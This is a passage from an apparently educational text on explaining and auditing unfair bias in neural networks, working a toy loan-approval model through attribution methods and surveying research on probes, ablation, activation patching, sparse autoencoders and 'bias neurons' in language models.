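The northern applicant's credits are 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for income, 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 for repayment record and 1 × 2 = 2.0 for postcode. They add up to 5.4, but z is 0.9 because the bias terms contribute −4.5. The southern applicant's postcode again gets 0, and it would get 0 even if h2 were on, because her x3 is 0. An engineer who had coded south as 1 and north as 0 would have found the reverse problem.

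Layer-wise relevance propagation starts at the other end. It takes the output as an amount of "relevance" and passes it back layer by layer, giving each neuron or input the share it contributed to the total it fed into:

Ri = Σj (xi × wij / total of neuron j) × Rj

Here Rj is the relevance that neuron j received, wij is the weight from i to j, and the total includes the bias term. For the northern applicant:

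1. The output starts with 0.9. Its total consists of 1.2 from h1, 1.2 from h2 and −1.5 from the bias term, so these three receive 1.2, 1.2 and −1.5.
2. h2 has 1.2 to pass on. Its total of 0.6 consists of 0.6 from income, 1 from postcode and −1 from the bias term. Income receives 0.6/0.6 × 1.2 = 1.2, postcode 1/0.6 × 1.2 = 2.0, and the bias term −2.0.
3. h1 passes on its 1.2 in the same way: 1.2 to income, 1.0 to repayment record and −1.0 to its bias term.

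Income gets 2.4, repayment record 1.0 and postcode 2.0, the same values as in gradient × input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves that the two methods always match when every activation function is a ReLU. Unlike gradient × input, the relevance rule also shows students the −2.0 at h2's bias term. Postcode's 2.0 is more than twice the z of 0.9, but most of it goes to overcoming a neuron threshold.

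Sarpong and Commey state that the match fails in networks with bias terms. Both statements are true because the rule has two versions. If the total excludes the bias terms, h1 and h2 each receive half of the 0.9, and postcode receives 1/1.6 of h2's 0.45, which is 0.28. The inputs' credits now sum to 0.9, but they no longer show the threshold's contribution. Software may use either version, so an auditor has to check which one produced a figure.

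The division can also become unstable when a neuron's total is close to 0, so programs usually add a small constant. But a constant of 0.1 would cut postcode's relevance from 2.0 to 1.54. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends calculating the rule as gradient × input because that involves no division.

### Integrated gradients: adding up slopes along a path

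Sundararajan and colleagues' own method avoids the flat spots by measuring the slope at many points instead of one. It needs a baseline, a reference input x′ to start from. The method moves every feature from the baseline to the applicant's values at a steady rate and averages the slopes on the way:

credit = (xi − x′i) × ∫₀¹ ∂z/∂xi at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

The baseline is a southerner with an income of 0 and a repayment record of 0.5. As α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the northern applicant, income is 0.6α and postcode is α, so h2's total is 1.6α − 1, which becomes positive at α = 0.625. The slope with respect to postcode is 0 before that point and 2 after it, so the average slope is 2 × 0.375 = 0.75. Postcode changes by 1, so its credit is 1 × 0.75 = 0.75.

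h1 is on along the whole path, which gives income an average slope of 2 + 0.75 = 2.75 and a credit of 0.6 × 2.75 = 1.65. Repayment record doesn't move and gets 0. The credits sum to 2.4, the difference between the applicant's z of 0.9 and the baseline's −1.5.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026), which uses the method to compare groups, averages the slopes at T evenly spaced points. With ten points, postcode gets 0.80, and with a hundred it gets 0.76. A single point gives 2.0, the same as gradient × input. Sundararajan and colleagues say the usual number of points is 20 to 300.

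### Shapley values: averaging over orders of arrival

Suppose the features "arrive" one at a time, each switching from its baseline value to the applicant's. The credit for a feature is the change in z when it arrives, averaged over every possible order. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised this rule in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group of players, and it is usually written as

φi = Σ over S of |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

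S is a set of features already switched over, |S| is the number of features in S, d is the total number of features, and v(S) is the value of z when only the features in S are switched over. The fraction is the chance that exactly the features in S come before feature i.

With the same baseline as before, repayment record never changes, so only the order of income and postcode matters:

| Income | Postcode | z |
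|---|---|---|
| 0 | south | −1.5 |
| 0.6 | south | −0.3 |
| 0 | north | −1.5 |
| 0.6 | north | 0.9 |

Adding postcode first leaves z at −1.5, so its contribution is 0. Adding postcode after income raises z from −0.3 to 0.9, a contribution of 1.2. Postcode's average contribution is therefore 0.6. Income contributes 1.2 when added first and 2.4 when added second, an average of 1.8.

The two methods divide h2's contribution of 1.2 differently. Income and postcode are both needed to switch h2 on, so Shapley's rule gives each of them half, 0.6. Integrated gradients divides the contribution in proportion to how much each feature moved h2's total, which was 1 for postcode and 0.6 for income, so postcode gets 0.75 and income gets 0.45.

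*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, a method based on Shapley values that is now one of the most widely used explanation tools. Calculating the values exactly requires 2ᵈ versions of an input with d features, or more than a million for 20 features, so SHAP software usually samples these versions or uses the structure of a particular kind of model.

### One postcode, several credits

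The twin comparison gives 0.9 − (−0.3) = 1.2 for the northern applicant and −1.2 for the southern one. With it, the list is complete:

| Method | Question it answers | Northern applicant | Southern applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast would z rise if postcode rose a little? | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | What is postcode's slope times its value? | 2.0 | 0 |
| Relevance, bias terms included | What share of z passes back to postcode? | 2.0 | 0 |
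| Relevance, bias terms left out | The same, if only inputs may receive a share? | 0.28 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | How much did postcode add as all features moved together from the baseline? | 0.75 | 0 |
| Shapley value | How much did postcode add on average over all orders of arrival? | 0.6 | 0 |
| Twin comparison | How would z differ if only postcode differed? | 1.2 | −1.2 |

For someone who has been refused a loan, only the last row is any use so far. The other methods have their own strengths, which their inventors state as guarantees:

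| Method | Credits sum to the change from the baseline | A feature that alone changed the output gets credit | A feature the network ignores gets 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no | no | yes |
| Gradient × input | only in linear models | no | yes |
| Relevance, bias terms included | no; they sum to z once the bias terms' shares are added | no | yes |
| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | yes |
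| Shapley value | yes | yes | yes |
| Twin comparison | only if features don't interact | yes | yes |

Twin comparisons fail the first test because they count joint effects more than once. Setting the northern applicant's income back to 0 lowers z by 2.4, and setting her postcode back to south lowers it by 1.2. The two effects add up to 3.6, but making both changes lowers z by only 2.4. A claim such as "a third of the result came from postcode" requires credits that add up to the total change.

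Another guarantee is that two networks that give the same output for every input should give the same credits, however they were written. All the methods based on true slopes or on outputs alone satisfy this. Sundararajan and colleagues show that relevance propagation can violate it. Relevance propagation does satisfy it for ReLU networks with the bias terms included, because there it equals gradient × input.

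Integrated gradients, which follows a straight path, is provably the only single-path method that always gives equal credit to two features with identical roles and values. Shapley values are provably the only way to express an output as a sum of credits that satisfies SHAP's three conditions: the credits sum to the output, an absent feature gets zero credit, and a feature's credit never falls when a change to the model makes that feature contribute more.

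These proofs don't establish which of the two methods to use. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is 0 for both, and their actual values are 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, while Shapley's rule gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

### Choosing the baseline means choosing whom to compare with

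The southern applicant got 0 from integrated gradients and from Shapley's rule because the baseline was also a southerner. A feature that matches the baseline can't receive credit from either method. Other baselines give her postcode other credits:

| Baseline | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Southerner, income 0, repayment record 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Northerner, income 0, repayment record 0.5 | 0 | −0.6 |
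| Midpoint of all three features (0.5 each) | 0 | −0.1 |
| Her northern twin | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Each of the earlier 2,000 applicants in turn, averaged | −0.50 | −0.55 |

The second row is the most troubling because a northern baseline seems right for this case. As income rises steadily from 0 to 0.6 and postcode falls steadily from 1 to 0, h2's total is −0.4α, which is never positive, so the path misses every point at which postcode matters. Shapley's rule, by contrast, evaluates her income with a northern postcode.

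When the baseline is her twin, only postcode differs. Any method whose credits sum to the change must give postcode the whole −1.2, so all such methods agree.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the network's output is close to zero, such as a black image. This works well enough for recognising objects, but loan applicants have no equivalent neutral baseline because everybody lives somewhere. A baseline of "south" makes the treatment of southern applicants the norm. The midpoint favours neither part of the city, but it represents an applicant who lives half in each. According to Sarpong and Commey, Sturmfels and colleagues found in experiments that a zero baseline and an average baseline could give most features credits of opposite signs.

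A lender could also compare each applicant with the average for their own half of the city. The lender could then truthfully report that postcode received zero credit in all 2,000 decisions. The disadvantage would appear instead in the credits for income, which count double in the north.

Separate baselines can also create a difference that isn't there. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, imagine one applicant with an income of $60,000 from a group that averages $50,000 and another with $62,000 from a group that averages $55,000. Even if a model treats income identically for both groups, measuring each income from its group's average gives the first applicant credit proportional to $10,000 and the second credit proportional to $7,000. If both incomes are measured from $50,000, the amounts are $10,000 and $12,000, which reflect the real difference in income.

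They therefore use one baseline for both members of a pair, and prove that the baseline then doesn't affect the comparison, provided the slopes stay roughly constant between the baseline and the applicants. In the example network the slopes change, because h2 switches on partway. The difference between the twins' income credits is 0.11 when the baseline is the average southerner and 0.09 when it is the average northerner. Which shared baseline is used still matters a little, but far less than whether the twins share one.

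For a complaint about one decision, the most defensible baseline is a person who differs from the applicant only in the feature at issue, or a set of real applicants with similar finances. No baseline settles the causal question of what else would have been different if the applicant had belonged to another group.

### From one applicant to a group

To describe a whole group, an auditor has to combine the individual credits. With each of the 2,000 applicants in turn as the baseline, the average Shapley value for postcode is +0.5 among northerners and −0.5 among southerners. The average over everyone is 0, which hides the effect of postcode. Many reports avoid this by averaging the absolute values of the credits. That gives 0.5, which shows that postcode matters but not which group it hurts.

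Shapley credits sum to the output, so the differences between two groups' average credits sum to the difference between their average outputs. In the earlier example of a city where 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north, postcode's average credit is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 in group A and −0.3 in group B. The difference of 0.6 is the entire gap between the groups' average z. According to Ferrara, Lundberg proposed this use of Shapley values in 2020 to find which inputs drive a gap in a fairness measure. To break down a gap in selection rates rather than in z, one would have to apply the method to the yes-or-no decision.

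Averages can conceal unequal treatment. Through h2, an income of 0.9 gets a credit of 0.6 in the north but 0.2 in the south, and an income of 0.1 gets −0.6 in the north but −0.2 in the south. The credits for high and low incomes cancel, so income's average credit is 0 in both halves of the city.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) therefore compares whole distributions of credits. Its standard of "equal treatment" requires the credits to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. Mougan Navarro checks this with the test Ferrara describes, guessing people's group from their credits. The test needs no repayment labels, so a lender can run it before any loan falls due.

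The test will also react if one group simply has lower incomes, even when the network treats equal incomes equally. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), Popoola and Sheppard propose comparing only people who match on the features relevant to the task:

P(E(X) ∈ · | Xrel = xrel, A = a) = P(E(X) ∈ · | Xrel = xrel, A = b)

E(X) is the explanation, here the list of credits, Xrel is the set of relevant features, and A is the group. This removes the false alarms, but it won't flag the use of postcode if the lender counts postcode as relevant.

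In their credit study, Popoola and Sheppard match each person with the nearest person in the other group who has similar finances and the same label. They look especially for pairs who get the same decision for different reasons. In the example network, a northerner and a southerner with incomes and repayment records of 0.9 are such a pair. Both get loans, but only the northerner's income counts twice.

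On two standard datasets and American mortgage data, models already adjusted by other methods for equal outcomes still showed substantial differences of this kind. Training against these differences reduced them, with a modest loss in performance. However, matching on the label is less reliable when the label records past approvals, as in the ten loan files, because a southerner whom the old officers wrongly refused will be matched with a northerner they also refused.

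The size of a credit is also a poor guide to which decisions an auditor should reopen. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) examines software that screens job applicants. It separates features into proxies and legitimate qualifications, then changes the proxies and checks the decision. Ranking by raw attribution size failed to identify the decisions that the proxies had changed. The same can happen in the example network, where postcode has a credit of 1.8 for the pair with values of 0.9, and both get the loan. Its credit is only 1.2 for the original twins, but one of them is refused.

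### Do the explanations help in practice?

The largest test of these methods as tools against unfair bias uses hate-speech classifiers, programs that label comments as toxic or not. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied two older language models trained as classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa. They also asked three small chat models for yes-or-no answers, Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) and two sizes of Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion). The comments came from two public collections, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, and each mentioned a race (Black or white), a sex, or a religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). The researchers removed comments with slurs because a slur is fair evidence of toxicity.

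Their main measure, individual unfairness, is how much the probability of the predicted answer changes when they swap the words for one group with those for another. On Civil Comments, the average change for BERT was 3.2 percentage points for race, 0.7 for sex and 1.3 for religion. They also measured gaps between groups in accuracy, false-positive rates and false-negative rates.

**Spotting biased predictions.** Wang and colleagues computed attributions with 16 variants of the common methods and took the largest credit given to any group word in a comment. They then asked how closely this credit tracked individual unfairness, where a correlation of 1 would be perfect. These are the results for race on Civil Comments, with a small trial on human auditors in the last column:

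| Explanation | BERT | Qwen3, 4 billion | Human auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (blank out the word), sign ignored | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients, overall size | 0.57 | 0.25 | not tested |
| Integrated gradients, average | 0.45 | 0.04 | not tested |
| Gradient × input, overall size | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
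| Gradient × input, average | 0.30 | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each word draws on the others in a language model. A word's embedding has hundreds of entries, each with its own credit, and these credits can be combined into one number by taking their average or their overall size (the square root of the sum of squares). If two entries receive +0.5 and −0.5, their average is 0, but their overall size is 0.71. Ignoring the sign helped in most cases, apparently because the methods are better at detecting whether a word matters than at identifying the direction of its effect.

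Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations detect biased predictions effectively, which is a reasonable conclusion for BERT. For the chat model, the best correlation is 0.32, so the credit accounts for about a tenth of the variation in unfairness. That is enough to decide which comments to check first, but not to rule out unfairness in any of them. The correlations are averages of absolute values, so those near 0 are about what chance would produce.

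An auditor who can swap the group words can measure individual unfairness directly, as the researchers did, and has little need to estimate it from attributions. Attributions would be more useful where nobody can list all the words to swap. In one check that supports this use, attributions for a handful of pronouns still predicted unfairness measured with 222 words for each sex.

The usual test of an explanation's quality masks the words given the most credit and measures how far the prediction drops. This test did not identify the methods that correlated best with unfairness. For BERT, a method called DecompX scored 16.08 on the test and unsigned occlusion scored 0.79, but DecompX's correlation with unfairness was 0.40, compared with 0.66 for unsigned occlusion.

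Asking a language model to judge which predictions were biased worked less well than using gradients. Qwen3 reviewed 4,000 of its own predictions and flagged 86 as biased, but those 86 were less unfair on average than the rest. The larger GPT-OSS-120B flagged 399, with an average unfairness of 4.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the others. Flagging the half of the predictions with the largest gradients produced a wider gap, with an average of 5.0 points for that half and 0.1 for the other. Much stronger language models now exist, and they may be better judges.

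**Choosing a fairer model.** The explanations weren't a reliable way to choose a fairer model. Wang and colleagues ranked seven versions of each classifier and four of each chat model by how much credit the explanations gave to group words on a validation set of 200 to 500 comments. No explanation method consistently ranked the models as well as measuring individual unfairness directly on the same comments. For the chat models, the direct measurement gave a perfect ranking and often took less computation. Training a model to be fairer can change how credit is spread over its inputs, so a model with less credit on group words doesn't necessarily have less unfair bias. For gaps in error rates, neither approach predicted the test results better than chance.

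**Reducing unfair bias in training.** The researchers added a penalty to the loss for credit given to group words:

loss = task loss + α × average credit of the group words

α sets how much the penalty counts. They chose it by balancing accuracy against fairness on validation data, and attribute to this their better results than an earlier study that tuned for accuracy alone. With integrated gradients as the penalty, BERT's gap between races in false-negative rates fell from 8.9 points to 2.1, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. The gap in false-positive rates rose from 1.0 point to more than 3. Across all methods, the gap in false-negative rates improved most consistently.

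Wang and colleagues reduced individual unfairness for race to 0.001 points by combining a gradient × input penalty with extra training comments in which the group words had been swapped. That figure is hard to judge without the classifier's accuracy, which they don't give, because a classifier that gave every comment the same score would have an unfairness of 0.

**Supporting human auditors.** Six people looked at 48 comments with explanations and rated from 1 to 5 how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial stereotypes. Their ratings correlated best with measured unfairness when the explanations used unsigned occlusion or attention. The explanation they found easiest to read, the overall size of gradient × input, was among the least helpful. With 48 comments, these correlations could easily be off by 0.25 either way. Nobody rated the comments without an explanation, so the trial can't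 show that any of the explanations is better than simply reading the comment.

Later work on text has begun to test whether explanations are equally good for every group. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) compares the words a model relies on with the words human readers marked as evidence, separately for each group. It uses both integrated gradients and SHAP, because a result found with both is less likely to come from a quirk of one method. This precaution is sensible but limited, since both methods give the southern applicant's postcode a score of 0 when the baseline is also southern.

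## Tracing a biased decision through the hidden layers

Attribution methods connect a decision to its inputs but don't show what happens in the hidden layers. The example network has only two hidden neurons, so it is easy to see that h2 led to the denial of the southern applicant's loan. In a language model, researchers have to find such a neuron by experiment, and some experiments give much stronger evidence than others.

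### Probes: what a layer contains

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a fact about the input, such as the applicant's postcode, from the activations in one layer. If the probe predicts well, the layer contains that information. As with the earlier tests for proxies among the inputs, a good prediction doesn't mean the network uses the information.

Suppose the example network has a third hidden neuron, h3 = ReLU(x3), with an output weight of 0. Its activation is 1 for northerners and 0 for southerners, so a probe can read the postcode from it perfectly, but h3 never changes anyone's z. A probe does equally well on h2, which is also on for northerners and off for southerners, but h2 is the neuron that led the network to refuse the applicant's loan. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a neuron affects the decision.

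Trained networks can have the same gap. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a network of about 104,000 weights on people's answers to dilemmas in which a driverless car must hit one of two groups. They could recover which group scored higher in the network's ranking 95% of the time from just 45 of the 256 neurons in one layer. But removing those neurons lowered the network's agreement with that ranking only from 92.1% to 90.8%. Always giving the more common answer would reach 77.7%.

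Information about a group can also affect a model's internal state without noticeably changing its answers. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that a user's stated race or gender changed the models' internal estimate of the user's expertise but had little effect on the measured property of the answers. Socioeconomic status affected both.

### Ablation: what happens without a neuron

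To ablate a neuron, a researcher fixes its activation at some value, usually 0, and runs the network again. With h2 at 0, the northern twin's z falls from 0.9 to −0.3 and she is refused too. Setting h3 to 0 changes nothing. Ablation therefore shows that h2 affects the decision, while h3 only holds a copy of the postcode.

Setting h1 to 0 also lowers the northern twin's z to −0.3, although h1 has the same value for both applicants, so this test doesn't distinguish h2 from h1. Removing any neuron that contributes to z can change a decision, even if that neuron isn't a source of bias.

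The replacement value also affects how many applicants get the loan. Across the earlier population of 2,000 applicants, h2 averages 0.25. If the researcher fixes h2 at 0.25 instead of 0, both twins have a z of 0.2 and get the loan. Either value removes the gap between north and south. With h2 at 0, everyone faces the old southern condition, an income and repayment record that add up to at least 1.25, and the lender approves 28% of each half of the city. With h2 at 0.25, the sum only has to reach 1, and the lender approves 50% of each half.

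### Activation patching: swapping one neuron between twins

Activation patching replaces a neuron's activation with the one it had in a different run. Putting the northern twin's h2 of 0.6 into the southern twin's run raises z from −0.3 to 0.9, and the southerner gets the loan. Swapping h1 changes nothing, because it is 0.6 in both runs. Only this test singles out h2:

| Test | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
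| Probe for postcode | no better than guessing | perfect | perfect |
| Northern twin's decision with the neuron at 0 | refused | refused | approved |
| Southern twin's decision with the northern activation | refused | approved | refused |

The result depends on the two applicants being well matched. If the northern applicant had an income of 0.9 instead of 0.6, her h1 would be 0.9, and copying it into the southern run would give a z of 0.3 and a loan. That loan would result from the difference in income.

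In a language model, researchers often start with whole layers. *It's How You Ask* (2026) ran the same request in wording associated with women and in wording associated with men, then copied activations from one run to the other, layer by layer. It measured the change in the answer by KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. (For the southern twin's chance of approval, it is 0.17 after the h2 patch and 0 after the h1 patch.) Patches in layers 0 to 7 had the largest effect, and a probe for the wording was most accurate at layer 5. The agreement between the patches and the probe is better evidence than the probe alone, but KL divergence doesn't give the direction of a change, so it can't show whether an answer became less fair.

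A patch can also be partial or exaggerated. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model handles demographic identity, uses the formula

x ← x + α(d − x)

Here x is the original activation and d is the one from the other run. An α of 1 is a full swap, and the study also uses an α of 5. Patching the southern twin's h2 with an α of 0.25 is enough to get her the loan. An α of 5 would set h2 to 3, but h2 can't exceed 1 for a real applicant. An exaggerated patch like this shows how the network would respond to an activation that no input produces.

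The same study describes two controls. One copies the activation from some other group, to check whether any change of identity would have the same effect. The other shuffles the 128 numbers in the copied activation, which keeps their overall size but destroys their pattern. If the shuffled patch changes the answer just as much, the original patch changed it only by disturbing the network.

### Direct and indirect effects

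Postcode can reach z in the example network only through h2. Suppose the lender adds a direct link from postcode to the output neuron:

z = 2h1 + 2h2 + 0.5x3 − 1.5

The northern twin's z is now 1.4 and the southern twin's is still −0.3, a gap of 1.7. Changing the southern twin's postcode to north while holding h2 at 0 raises her z by 0.5, which is the direct effect of postcode. Keeping her postcode the same and patching in the northern twin's h2 raises her z by 1.2, which is the indirect effect through h2.

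These effects add up to the whole gap because the output neuron adds its inputs. In the final scores, however, the direct effect of 0.12 and the indirect effect of 0.29 sum to 0.41, while the total effect is 0.38. A claim that "three-quarters of the effect passed through this layer" therefore depends on the scale used to measure the effect.

Statisticians call this causal mediation analysis. Vig and colleagues applied it to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), using sentences about professions such as nursing to see how GPT-2 models came to prefer "he" or "she". They found the effects concentrated in a small part of the network. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Weng and colleagues later used the method on models that combine pictures and text, and identified image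 features as the main source of unfair bias.

Language models have a bypass like the 0.5 link around every layer. Each layer adds its output to a list of numbers called the residual stream, and later layers take the total as input. Ablating a neuron blocks one route, but the same information may continue along many others.

### Sparse autoencoders: splitting activations into features

A neuron in a large network often responds to several unrelated things. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three facts about an applicant. It might use the activations (1, 0) for "lives in the north", (−0.5, 0.87) for "self-employed" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "has defaulted before". Both neurons respond to more than one fact, so ablating either would disturb several at once.

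A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. An and colleagues write it, in slightly simplified form, as

f = ReLU(W₁(v − b₁))

v̂ = W₂f + b₂

v is the list of activations, and f is a longer list of features. W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are bias terms, and v̂ is an attempt to rebuild v from f. Training minimises

‖v − v̂‖² + λ × (sum of the features)

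so the features must preserve the information in v while most of them stay at 0. λ sets how strongly the training favours zeros.

In the small example, suppose each row of W₁ is one of the three patterns. For someone who lives in the north and to whom neither of the other facts applies, the three totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0. Only the "north" feature is on, and a researcher can switch it off without changing the others. The separation is imperfect when facts occur together. A self-employed northerner has totals of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the "north" and "self-employed" features both come out at half strength.

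Samuel Marks and colleagues showed in 2024 how to use such features to reduce a classifier's reliance on gender. They trained the classifier to predict professions from biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it learned to rely on gender. They then split its activations into features, inspected the influential ones, and switched off those they judged to be about gender. Afterwards, the classifier relied much more on information about the profession.

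An and colleagues did something similar with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions. They looked for features that were active for at least 90% of one gender's examples but not for the other's, and switched off the strongest for each gender. Doing this on the text side reduced a measure of gender skew (0 is an even split) from 33.5 to 16.2 when CLIP retrieved 1,000 faces for captions about occupations. On the image side, the same method left the skew for captions about activities unchanged at about 20. The largest reduction in occupation skew, to 10.2, came from another method that doesn't identify any features.

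### A few neurons or the whole network?

Four studies looked for where language models store stereotypes and got very different answers. *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (Voria, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reports one to three neurons per stereotype. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) finds stereotype-related activations in every layer. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2026) finds most of the relevant neurons in the top layers. *Fairness Pruning* (Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López, 2026) does too, although ablating the neurons it identified had less predictable effects.

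| Study | Models (weights) | Neurons selected | Effect of setting them to 0 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voria and colleagues | four versions of BERT (110 or 340 million) | those credited with filling in the stereotyped group | perplexity on stereotypes rises to 1.7–2.3 times its old level | perplexity on other stereotypes rises to 1.3–2.0 times |
| D'Souza | GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | those most useful to a probe | preference for stereotypes falls from 56.0% to 55.9% and from 58.2% to 57.7% (50% is neutral) | almost none |
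| Gamboa and colleagues | Llama 3.1 (8 billion), Gemma 3 (4 billion), Olmo 3 (7 billion) | those credited with the gap between a stereotyped answer and its alternative | bias score falls by 85%, 22% and 26% | 10.3, 4.4 and 1.5 points on knowledge tests |
| Martra and colleagues | Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion), Salamandra (2 billion) | those that change most between twin prompts, in either direction | bias score rises or falls, depending on how many neurons | about 0.5% of ability scores in the smallest model |

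Voria and colleagues collected 1,018 stereotypes, such as the claim that young people lack a work ethic, and wrote ten sentences for each with the group blanked out for BERT to fill in. They then applied integrated gradients to neurons instead of inputs, with an activation of 0 as the baseline. For the northern twin's h2, this gives 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, the same as ablation. In BERT, an average of 1.3 to 2.5 neurons per stereotype received high credit. To test these neurons, the researchers switched off about 13 to 18 at a time for each category, such as age or religion.

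Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty; for a single word, it is 1 divided by the word's probability. It rose clearly, so these neurons do affect the answers. But the rise doesn't establish that BERT became less biased. Suppose a model gives "women" a probability of 0.2 and "men" 0.1, and an ablation halves both. Perplexity for "women" doubles from 5 to 10, but the model still gives "women" twice the probability of "men". The neurons also weren't always specific to one kind of stereotype. In the BERT version with the largest effect, perplexity rose to 2.34 times its old level on the targeted stereotypes and to 2.03 times on stereotypes from other categories, which were used for comparison.

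D'Souza first compared GPT-2's activations for a stereotype, its opposite and an unrelated word. In the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one word at a time, the 200 neurons with the highest ratios between these activations came from all twelve layers. One ratio was above 700,000. Ratios this large probably result from dividing by an activation close to zero, since 0.7 divided by 0.000001 is 700,000. High ratios did not reliably identify the neurons that caused the bias. Ablating the top 100 neurons one by one reduced the probability of stereotypes by 0.03% or less on average, and nearly half of the ablations increased it.

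D'Souza then trained a probe on the attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between words. The probe distinguished stereotyped sentences from their opposites 73% of the time in GPT-2 and 80% in Llama. Removing about 5% of the neurons from its input reduced its accuracy to chance. But removing the most influential neurons from the language models barely changed the models' preference for stereotypes, as the table shows.

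D'Souza attributes this to the residual stream, which carries the information past the ablated neurons. That is plausible, because a probe on GPT-2's word embeddings, before any layer has processed them, was also right 73% of the time. But that result also suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the probe may have learned to recognise unpleasant words, since the stereotyped sentences include words such as "dirty" where their opposites have "clean". If so, removing the neurons that helped the probe would have little effect on a stereotype.

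Gamboa and colleagues also used integrated gradients, but credited each neuron for its effect on the difference in probability between two answers, such as "women" and "men". A neuron that raises both probabilities equally gets no credit. They selected neurons using one set of stereotypes and tested them on another, the question-answering benchmark BBQ, in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. In Llama, most of the selected neurons were in layers 31 and 32 of 32, although those for disability were more concentrated in early layers.

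Martra and colleagues compared prompts that differ in one word, as in "A [man/woman] approached the officer on the street". The average signal was strongest in the final layer for every model, language and category they tested. But each neuron in these models multiplies two values, and this finding depends on whether one measures before or after the multiplication. In Salamandra, the 50 most responsive neurons were spread across 15 to 18 different layers when measured before the multiplication, but only 1 to 4 when measured after it.

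**Removing a neuron can increase bias.** Martra and colleagues scored neurons by how much they responded to the changed word, ignoring the direction of the response. Suppose the example network also had a neuron that lowered every northerner's z by 0.8. It would partly cancel h2, leaving a gap of 0.4 between the twins, and both neurons would score highly. Removing the new neuron would triple the gap to 1.2, and removing h2 instead would reverse it to −0.8.

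In the smaller Llama model, ablating five neurons reduced the bias score for religion from 5.3% to 3.7% on questions without enough information to answer, but ablating 40 raised it to 6.7%. Ablating the same five neurons for race made a continuation about a police officer approaching a Black man less violent, and one about a Latino family moving into a neighbourhood more hostile. Martra and colleagues attribute the contrast with the BERT study to the sign of each neuron's effect, since Voria's method selects only neurons that push towards the stereotype.

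The method for selecting neurons clearly matters. Gamboa and colleagues also tried selecting neurons by how exclusively they were active for biased text. In the same Llama model, on the same test, ablating those neurons reduced the bias score by 20%, compared with 85% for neurons selected by integrated gradients. The model matters about as much, because ablating neurons selected by integrated gradients reduced the score by only 22% in Gemma.

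Prompts affect which neurons a method finds. In Llama, 31% of the top 500 neurons for English stereotypes were also among the top 500 for Chinese ones, but Chinese and Filipino shared only 12%. D'Souza's probe used attention heads, while the other three studies covered only feed-forward neurons, so some of their results can't contradict each other. "One to three neurons" fairly describes what integrated gradients finds in BERT with blanked-out sentences, but it is weak evidence about language models in general.

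### When a "bias neuron" also does useful work

h2 contains northerners' incomes as well as their postcodes. Ablating it removes the unfair advantage, but also half the weight that the network gives to a northerner's income, which may be a good predictor of repayment. A real neuron may have many more jobs than that.

Gamboa and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because the model with the largest drop in bias, Llama, also lost the most ability. Its accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions fell from 53.5% to 43.2%. Guessing would score about 25%, so Llama lost over a third of its advantage over guessing.

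The loss of ability may even have helped the bias score. A BBQ question might describe two people and ask which of them did something bad, without giving enough information to tell. The right answer is "unknown", and the score is

s = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of stereotyped answers − 1)

The share counts only answers that name one of the two people. A model that never answered "unknown" and picked a person at random would have a share of 0.5 and a score of 0, the same as a model that was always right. A lower score alone therefore can't show whether a model is fairer or is guessing at random more often.

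Shifting an activation is gentler than deleting it. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, find the direction in which activations differ on average between two groups, then move every activation to the midpoint along that direction:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

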